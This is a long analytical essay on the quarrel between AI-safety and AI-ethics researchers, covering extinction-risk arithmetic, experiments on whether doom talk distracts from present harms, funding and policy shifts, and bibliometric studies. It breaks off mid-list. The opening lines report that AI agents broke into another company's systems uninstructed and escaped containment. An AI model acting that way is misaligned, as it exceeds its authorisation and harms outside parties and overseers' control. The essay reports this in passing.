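Few people on either side now dispute that agents broke into another company's systems without being instructed to, or that OpenAI had failed to contain them. Christiano and Gebru also agree on whether the industry's own efforts are good enough. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* that her organisation focuses on what people experience today, not on self-improving AI. But she attributes both kinds of danger to companies under pressure deciding too quickly to build or release something.

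The two sides still disagree about what the facts are early evidence of. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* describes a CNN interview late in the year in which Gebru again contrasted hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines with existing problems such as discrimination and opaque decisions. By then, AI agents had done some of what those scenarios describe, but no one had shown that they could do it on a catastrophic scale.

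The standard of evidence is also starting to appear in law. Illinois passed what the Chicago Crusader calls the first American law to require independent AI audits, which will begin in 2028. The Crusader accepts the warnings about extinction, but objects that the auditors will look only for dangers of that kind, and wants them to examine lending and policing too. Under the law, an auditor can inspect a company's most advanced model for signs of deception but won't have to ask why a gunshot detection system mistook a firecracker for a gunshot.

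## Whose interests come first, and whether one concern crowds out the other

A state can't spend the same money on auditing advanced models and on checking gunshot detectors, so somebody has to decide which people to protect first. That decision is partly moral, because it depends on how much a person wrongly denied help today matters compared with people who might die in a catastrophe or never be born because of one. It is also partly factual, because it depends on whether talk of extinction takes attention, money and law-making away from present harms, as many fairness-focused researchers say. Whether they are right doesn't depend on anyone's view of future generations.

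### Ten thousand benefit claims or one chance in ten million

Suppose a government can afford to stop 10,000 wrongful denials of disability benefits or to cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, but not both. The extinction project would cost about $10 million, based on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what AI safety spending achieves. That is $1,000 for each denial the other project would stop.

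To compare the projects by total benefit, the government has to judge how bad a wrongful denial is. Write *d* for the harm of an average denial as a fraction of the harm of a death, and *N* for the number of lives that depend on avoiding extinction. The two projects do equal good when

10,000 × *d* = *N* / 10,000,000

| Who counts | *N* | Expected lives saved | Harm per denial at which the projects tie |
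|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 820 | 8.2% of a death |
| Future people too, if the risk of extinction stays high | 50 billion | 5,000 | Half a death |
| Future people too, if the risk becomes very low | 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 1,000 deaths |

If only living people count, the ranking is debatable. If a death takes away 40 years of life on average, 8.2% of a death is a little over three years. Few delayed payments do that much damage, but a denial that leaves someone homeless or without treatment could. With 10¹⁴ people in the sum, the ranking is clear, because the loss becomes a thousand deaths and no denial is as bad as that.

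The figure of 5,000 comes from a simple model that Thorstad uses in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) to press his point about cumulative risk. Suppose that extinction has the same probability *r* in every century, and that *v* people live in each century humanity survives. If humanity gets through this century, the expected number of people from now on is *v*/*r*. Lowering this century's risk by a small amount *δ* therefore saves

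*δ* × *v* / *r*

lives on average. With *δ* at one in ten million, *v* at ten billion and *r* at 20%, the answer is 5,000. In this model, a higher risk makes the same reduction less valuable, because people who escape this century's disaster will probably meet another one soon. Someone who warns that humanity lives in permanently dangerous times has weakened the astronomical argument for protecting this particular century.

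To get 10¹⁴ lives from the same formula, the risk in later centuries has to fall to one in 10,000. Many longtermists expect such a fall because they see the present as a "time of perils", which humanity might leave behind by spreading to other planets or by building a superintelligence that protects it. Thorstad doubts that they have good grounds for this. His argument greatly reduces the longtermist figure, but it doesn't always reverse the ranking. Even a 1% chance of the safe future is worth 100,000 expected lives, which outweighs 10,000 denials even if each were as bad as a death. The ranking reverses only if the probability is below 0.1%.

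An expected 820 lives is also a strange quantity, because the extinction project has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to anybody. The benefits project would almost certainly help thousands of people. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan replies that a one-in-a-billion chance is hardly anybody's reason for working on AI. People who worry about the danger tend to think it is large and near, and longtermist philosophers treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. This is a fair reply about the size of the risk, but a large risk can still be hard to change, and one project's contribution may be as tiny as one vote in a national election.

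### Is never being born a loss?

Brennan quotes Émile Torres, who says longtermists would consider the "nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people" the worst part of an AI apocalypse, and the deaths of eight billion living people a lesser tragedy. Torres concludes that longtermism straightforwardly implies neglecting or even harming people today if this makes those trillions more likely to exist.

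Brennan answers that ordinary moral views also give weight to people who don't exist yet. Most of the damage from climate change, for example, will fall on those people. Many people accept high petrol prices to keep an island above water in a hundred years, even though those prices hurt someone who has to choose between dinner and driving to work.

The analogy supports only part of the longtermist case. Islanders will be born in the next century whether or not the sea rises, and if it does, they will lose their homes. But after an extinction, nobody would be alive to miss the centuries that didn't happen. So a person can consistently care about the islanders, use the figure of 820 for extinction, and deny that anyone is harmed by never being conceived. Other people think a good life adds something to the world and its absence is a loss, even if nobody experiences that loss. Philosophers have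 argued about this since Parfit, and observing AI systems won't settle it.

Brennan thinks that less depends on the question than Torres supposes. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between charities for present people and charities for future people, because the easiest gains in any one area run out. Healthy and educated people in a peaceful world are also better placed to deal with whatever comes later. On this account, Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry about the climate. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That goes too far, because in the example, deciding to count future people raises the value of the same project from 820 lives to 10 million, a factor of about 12,000, without changing anybody's beliefs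 about machines. Brennan is right about a narrower group, people who think the danger is both high and cheap to reduce, since they will want to prevent it whether or not they count future people.

Häggström has moved in that direction for practical reasons. He still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public. He finds it roundabout to tell sceptics about people thousands of years from now when he could tell them that they and their families may die within years, and he suspects the longtermist argument makes the matter sound less urgent.

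### Can a larger total outweigh a claim?

The formula counts a wrongful denial as a fraction of a death and adds the fractions together. Many people in the fairness-focused school reject one or both steps.

One reason to stop the wrongful denials first is that whoever causes a harm owes a remedy for it. Like Michigan after its false fraud accusations, a benefits office owes a remedy to anyone it wrongly turns away, whatever else the money could do. If the government in the example is the one making the denials, it has to stop them first, and the extinction project has to compete for whatever money is left. This argument is strong when applied to governments and companies that harm people, but much weaker when applied to a private donor, who has wronged none of the claimants and has to choose between two groups of strangers.

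Another reason concerns adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's.

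This helps the benefit claimants even though dying is worse than losing a payment, because the extinction project would raise each living person's chance of survival by only one in ten million, rather than save any identified person. For someone with 40 years left, that is an expected gain of about two minutes of life, which is closer to a few moments of football than to a lost home. All 8.2 billion people alive would have a claim of roughly this size. The philosopher Emma Curran argues along similar lines in "Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk" (2022) that people who refuse to add up small claims have little reason to accept longtermist conclusions.

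But by the same reasoning, much of public health would be unjustified. A crash barrier improves each driver's chances only slightly, yet building enough of them reliably saves lives. Anyone who defends crash barriers has to allow some adding up of small chances. They could still treat extinction differently, because the barriers will almost certainly save some people, while the project to reduce extinction risk will almost certainly save nobody. Whether that difference matters morally is disputed, and anyone who disregards such unlikely benefits would also have to disregard most precautions against rare disasters, including ones that fairness researchers would want.

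Alice Crary, a moral philosopher at the New School, objects to the standpoint behind such a formula. In "Against 'Effective Altruism'" (2021) and "The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism" (2023), she argues that people who survey the world's suffering from a detached, impartial position miss much of what matters morally, because seeing it requires attention to particular lives and social relations. She also argues that the method steers money towards measurable remedies and leaves in place the institutions that cause the suffering. In the example, an agency whose managers earn praise for cutting the rolls will produce another 10,000 wrongful denials next year. A project that corrects this year's denials scores well in the formula, but a campaign to change how the agency works may not appear in it, because nobody can say in advance how many denials it would stop.

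Effective altruists usually answer that their method allows for political reform when there are good reasons to expect it to work. This is true in principle, and longtermists accept far more speculative estimates about AI, such as how much a billion dollars reduces the chance of extinction. They therefore have little basis for objecting that the benefits of reforming a welfare agency are too uncertain to estimate. Crary's position has its own difficulty, since a foundation that declines to compare causes will still fund some and not others, and its reasons will be harder to see.

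Critics also object to how threats get onto the agenda. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made this complaint in an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She listed people whose lives AI systems already threaten or shape for the worse, among them low-wage workers, black people, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She said that waiting for a danger that includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the dangers to everyone else don't matter until then. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the same argument on behalf of the global South. It grants that nobody should play down existential risks entirely, but questions why wealthy countries get to call them the most important ones when misinformation was already doing damage in places like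 Kenya before chatbots arrived.

If AI killed everyone, low-wage workers would die too, and they would have had less say than anyone in whether to take the risk. That is a better reply to Whittaker than saying that the privileged would die, which is already her point. Her argument is a good reason to act now on harms to marginalised people, but it gives no reason to think that a danger to everybody is less serious because it includes the rich.

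### Does fear of extinction drive out concern about bias?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, co-author of "Gender Shades", argued that year that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. A British House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess such risks, disagrees with the *Nature* editorial.

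Häggström expected to describe a symmetrical quarrel, but he found few complaints from safety researchers about AI ethicists. The calls for the other side to step aside came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to ethicists' work, only to being told to be quiet. This may partly reflect whom he talks to, since he is a safety researcher himself. It may also be that safety researchers already had the attention of prime ministers and so didn't need to ask ethicists to step aside.

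Whether one concern crowds out the other depends on whether total attention is fixed. Suppose officials spend 100 hours a month on AI, with 60 on present harms and 40 on extinction risk, and a scare then adds 30 hours to extinction risk. If the total can't grow, the time spent on present harms falls to 30 hours. If the scare persuades officials to spend 140 hours on AI, present harms get 70, up from 60. Häggström thinks either outcome is possible and that we need evidence to know which one happened.

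The largest test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short opening texts on one topic, which was AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second study asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and the third asked for all three ratings.

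The doomsday headlines made people more inclined to believe AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right, ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, should have fallen. The table gives the changes among people who read the doomsday headlines. The adjusted *P* is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

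| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can cause | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| What AI can cause | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| What AI can cause | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which just misses the usual standard of significance. It is the only result that favours the distraction claim, and it didn't recur in Study 3. That study had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one from each category. Its figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point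 scale unlikely. People in all groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Readers have drawn stronger conclusions from this than it supports. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release than in the title of her article, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" occurring at the expense of present ones.

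An obvious limitation is that ratings don't make people choose between concerns. Someone can give extinction an eight and bias a nine, but a senator who spends an afternoon on a hearing about extinction can't spend it on bias. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the earlier studies to rank harms against one another, but their article tests the distraction claim with ratings. They also measured opinions shortly after people had read five headlines, so they couldn't observe how years of coverage affect an editor, a foundation or a ministry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence against a simple effect on individuals that leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and the choice of experts.

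Warnings about extinction may also draw less public attention away from other concerns than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organisations and a political communications agency, argue that such warnings had not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the scenario with their own lives. They say people become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote in November 2025, before the break-ins and resignations of 2026 brought the subject a much larger audience, so their account of the public mood may be out of date.

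### Attention, money and laws after 2023

Two early studies, which Häggström cites as preliminary, looked at the aftermath of the 2023 letters. Daniel Friedrich surveyed only 82 people and found that those he asked about AI safety first were somewhat more supportive of policies against AI bias than those who got the questions in the opposite order. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, wrote the other study, which is more useful because it covers institutions as well as opinions.

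Grunewald looked at grants, among other things. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the summer's headlines about extinction, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years. Its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without setting a deadline for spending it. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the spring of 2023, and several of the best-known critics of extinction talk gained Twitter followers faster than before.

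He also looked at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini welcomed it as quite comprehensive. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy that year. The main evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they didn't mean to minimise bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international and national processes could handle better.

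None of this measures what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had made AI of every kind more interesting to donors, journalists and politicians, and the Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald tried to account for the general boom with a statistical model of the search data, but most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, and with more interest in Emily Bender. But the model assumes that no hidden cause affected two of these topics at once, which is hard to believe for 2023. The grants and the executive order are still evidence against the more extreme predictions, such as a collapse in funding for fairness research.

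Some people still worried about the wording used to promote the executive order. On the day the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to cover threats to humanity as well as to individuals and vulnerable communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that even this broad definition anchored policy to "safe AI". Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, describes a problem that both schools could recognise. She argues that when safety comes to mean preventing extinction, people overlook the engineers repairing today's unreliable systems, and practical lawmakers may start to think the whole subject is science fiction.

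### What governments dropped in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the distraction claim predicts, since officials explicitly cut bias, the fairness school's main subject, but kept several of the longtermists' concerns.

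In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, which removed its provisions on both dangerous models and discrimination. In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that new instructions to outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute no longer included the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and called for reducing "ideological bias" instead. In June the administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. If longtermist warnings had pushed fairness aside, safety should have gained prominence, but the government dropped both terms at the same time.

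A change in politics explains the American case better than competition between the schools does. The new administration disliked regulation of AI companies, which counted against the longtermists, and anything it associated with diversity policies, which counted against the fairness-focused school. In Britain the reasons are harder to separate. The institute grew out of a taskforce on the most advanced models and had always focused mainly on them, so work on bias had less to lose there than at a general regulator. Still, when the government wanted to narrow the agenda, it readily classed bioweapons as a security matter but didn't do the same for wrongful denials of benefits.

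### The charge that the ideas are tainted

Gebru and Torres believe that the longtermist school's origins explain what is wrong with it. They coined the word TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these involve remaking human beings with technology, expecting superhuman machines or settling space. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the acronym saved space, because Bostrom alone had connections with so many of the movements that listing them for each person had become unmanageable. Gebru said that her own interest was mainly in eugenics.

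Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper appeared in *First Monday*. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In Jaiswal's account, the historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in the nineteenth century. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and the other movements grew up around it with many of the same people. Gebru and Torres say that the movements share a quasi-religious expectation of paradise or doom, a preoccupation with IQ, and in many cases the old eugenicists' prejudices. Several billionaires also support the movements. Gebru and Torres conclude that these beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, even though many people working on it don't hold them.

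The paper's claims about consequences are easier to assess than the genealogy. It argues that a system meant to do everything can't be tested properly, a point Gebru has made elsewhere, and that very large models use enormous resources and harm marginalised people most. It adds that a company can present its work on such systems as a safety effort and so avoid answering for the harm it does meanwhile. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* likewise says that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

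Brennan finds the concept useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon be very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to other stars. An outsider might miss these assumptions because neither man states them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

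Even an accurate genealogy wouldn't show that the warnings are false. Galton also gave statisticians correlation and regression, and ProPublica's reporters used a form of regression when they examined COMPAS, but this doesn't discredit their findings. An idea's history can still help us decide where to look for mistakes. If a field inherited the habit of treating intelligence as one quantity that a person or machine can have more of, then arguments that depend on that habit deserve a second look, but showing that they are wrong requires finding a mistake in the arguments themselves.

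Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of digging up old connections for page after page to escalate the conflict. His best example is a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, who had called the possibility of more intelligent machines replacing us a graver danger than biased ones, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Their paper, he writes, leaves out those last 14 words. The omission makes Hinton seem to dismiss the danger he ranked lower, when he was asking people to deal with both.

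But Häggström also concedes to Torres that there is some evidence for grouping safety researchers with accelerationists. He used to find this absurd, since one side wants to slow down and the other wants to speed up. The evidence he cites is that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction and went on racing to build the systems it warned about. He adds that for years many people in AI safety treated talk of a slowdown as almost taboo.

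### Who gains from the warnings?

Company leaders who say their product might end the world may be afraid of it or may be advertising it. In an interview with The Markup, Gebru objected to calling language models intelligent, because describing them as though they were human lets companies "relinquish their responsibility" for building safe systems. More recently, after the Hugging Face attack, she accused executives of talking about superintelligence to get rules they can enforce themselves.

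The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office for part of 2022, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in 2023. They observed that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had meanwhile put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson didn't dismiss the danger from such models, but they argued that the technical agenda couldn't deal with it either, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and future dangers.

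The safety researcher Stephen Casper makes much the same accusation in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*. He asks who benefits when companies admit that AI could be catastrophic but describe the problem mainly as one of technical alignment. He finds it convenient for the companies that their proposed solution could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

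*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the suspicion into steps that can be checked. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from real harms. But the investment may have come first, since ChatGPT could have attracted it and its speed could then have caused the fear. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less attention to bias, because companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper takes more seriously a version in which executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead. That could distract from present harms whether or not the executives believe what they say about extinction.

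SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against the claim that warnings about catastrophe are simply a way of getting rules that suit large companies, since the bill took those warnings seriously. It fits a more modest suspicion, that some companies would rather talk about catastrophic risk than be regulated for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions about people or handling sensitive data. The fairness-focused school had made the same argument for years, but Newsom used it to help justify vetoing a safety law without putting anything in its place.

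Some people who give warnings have also acted against their own financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in *Vox*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concludes from these agreements that OpenAI was trying to restrict discussion of all harms, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use one kind of harm to hide another.

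A sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right, and critics of the longtermist school have made sacrifices too. Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", and Torres has received death threats. An employee's sincerity also doesn't show that their employer is sincere, since executives may repeat the employee's warning for their own reasons.

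The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar arrangement in 1983. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they sincerely believed drinking was wrong. Bootleggers quietly supported the ban because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day. A licensing law for advanced AI could come about in the same way if researchers who fear extinction argue for it and large companies help draft the conditions. To find out whether that has happened, it is more useful to examine the draft than the researchers' motives. The relevant questions are what the tests cost, which companies can afford them, whether the companies choose their own auditors, and whether someone harmed by a licensed system can still sue.

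## What studies of the disagreement have found

Four research teams have studied this disagreement. Two counted papers to see whether researchers in the two fields work together or mention each other. A third analyzed arguments that guests had made on a podcast. The fourth asked people who disagreed about extinction risk to try to change each other's minds over eight weeks.

### Who writes papers with whom

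Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES and the large machine-learning meetings, and kept the 6,442 that were about AI safety or AI ethics. Of the pairs of researchers who had written a paper together, 83.1% were in the same field. If researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field, about half of the pairs would be, since the two fields are similar in size.

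The figure depends on how authors are assigned to fields. Roytburg and Miller listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and checked which ones each paper matched. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety terms, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise. The safety list includes "existential risk" but also "explainability", "jailbreaking" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "copyright". Someone who makes chatbots harder to trick therefore counts as a safety author even if she has never thought about extinction. A language model removed irrelevant papers, and its decisions agreed closely with human ones, but the keywords determined each paper's label.

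Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers were. Each author's label was based on all their papers together, which partly explains the higher share. If each paper by a safety researcher has a 10% chance of also matching an ethics term, she is more likely than not to count as mixed after seven papers.

The 83.1% doesn't seem to treat these mixed authors as a group of their own. Safety authors had 73.5% of their ties with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. Suppose that 100 ties cross between the fields and that there is no third group. There must then be 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, and

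(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The match is exact, which leaves no room for ties to mixed authors. The calculation may have left these authors out, which would ignore half of the people who publish regularly, including those most likely to work with both fields. Otherwise it put each of them on one side, so many of its safety authors have also written about ethics. Either way, the fields are probably less separate than the figure suggests.

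The abstract also reports that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller paired safety authors with ethics authors and traced the shortest chain of co-authors between them. The best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. Most scientific networks depend on a few prolific people, so this figure does not show that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the divide explains very little of the concentration.

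Their distance test is better evidence of separation. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But chains that short connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher, so the ethics side looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a closed camp.

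The study provides evidence that safety and ethics researchers write papers together less often than chance would predict. It can't show whether they read each other's work, and it leaves out the preprints and forum posts where much longtermist work appears.

### Do the schools ignore each other?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of AI ethics and AI safety papers. Kasirzadeh had previously argued that many small harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, so she already supported joint work between the two fields. The researchers collected all 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so they collected 1,780 papers from an earlier dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The collection ends in July 2025.

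A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" means how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and "integration" means how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text wasn't available online.

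| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, which is true of 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. But someone who measures how often speech recognition fails for people who stammer has no reason to discuss superintelligence, so leaving it out isn't a refusal. To show that ethics and safety researchers avoid each other, the study would need to compare their papers with those from two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well. Robotics and computer vision papers, for example,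 may mention each other's fields just as rarely.

The name "compartmentalised coexistence", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use for people who share conferences but talk past each other, can be similarly misleading. Suppose a paper showed that a hospital's scoring software had both a misspecified objective and an unfair effect, but didn't discuss what the schools think of each other. It would score high on integration and low on engagement, so it would count as coexistence, though it might bring the fields closer together than many essays about their relationship.

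The scores themselves are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also scored 272 papers by hand. These were the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when two scorers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, both mediocre. Where the scores differed, the two researchers then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair of numbers is the better guide because the researchers were no longer judging independently once they had read the model's reasons, though they call this an independent check.

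Errors of this kind hardly affect the finding that most papers say little or nothing about the other field, but they matter a lot for the rare modes. If the model misclassified just 2% of the disengaged papers, that would be 67 papers, more than it classified as critical bridging.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are ethics papers and six are safety papers. With that caution, this supports Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mostly from ethics. One example is the paper in which Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control premature. Safety researchers may be ruder on web forums, which the study doesn't cover.

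### Shared problems and critical bridging

To compare what the fields work on, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss. Racial disparities, face recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against automated decisions appear almost only in ethics papers, as do methods that involve the people affected. Catastrophic risks, hidden "backdoors" in models and collusion between AI systems appear almost only in safety papers. But the fields also share many subjects, though they usually approach them differently:

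| Shared subject | Usual concern in ethics papers | Usual concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Whether people can understand and act on a decision about them | Whether researchers can monitor and control the model |
| Tests and benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and loss of control |
| Models with published weights | Liability and accountability | Misuse |
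| Training data | Where the data came from and whether anyone consented | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| New conditions after training | Whether the model stays fair | Whether the model still works |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields should do more critical bridging, by which they mean working on shared problems while stating openly which differences can't be reconciled. Their proposal is more modest than most arguments that the two schools are addressing the same problem, since they don't ask the communities to merge or adopt one philosophy. They accept that bringing the communities together may be neither possible nor desirable, because separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken.

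They suggest five places to start. The largest is what a test of an AI system can prove, since researchers in both fields already complain that benchmarks don't measure what they're supposed to. Another is the safety of many AI systems acting together, which only six of the papers in the three rare modes address. The others are how open models should be, how outsiders can get enough authority to audit companies, and how safeguards interfere with one another.

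The last of these is the most convincing. For example, methods that reduce a language model's toxic output can also make it treat marginalised groups worse. A safety team might report the drop in toxicity without noticing the worse treatment, while a fairness team might measure the worse treatment without knowing which safeguard caused it. Whatever they think about the future, the two fields need each other to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

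The wider case for bridging has less support. The study doesn't compare the results of joint projects with those of separate ones, so its list of shared subjects shows that researchers could work together, but not that they would solve more problems that way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their approach may underestimate confrontation, which can be useful where a compromise would weaken the rules on AI. ProPublica's reporters confronted the makers of COMPAS instead of looking for common ground, and this led to important mathematical work in the field.

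About 30% of the 59 bridging papers and of the 32 confrontational ones discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward models are similarly over-represented in both groups. None of these 91 papers is about making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers. So when the fields engage with each other, whether to cooperate or to argue, they tend to discuss which values a system should serve and who gets to choose them, questions that better engineering won't answer.

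### Taking arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the point at which people's reasoning diverges. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form American interview show on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared.

Three language models worked through the transcripts. Two of them independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and the third compared their results and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types:

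- **Facts:** what is or was the case.
- **Forecasts:** what will happen.
- **Causal claims:** what leads to what.
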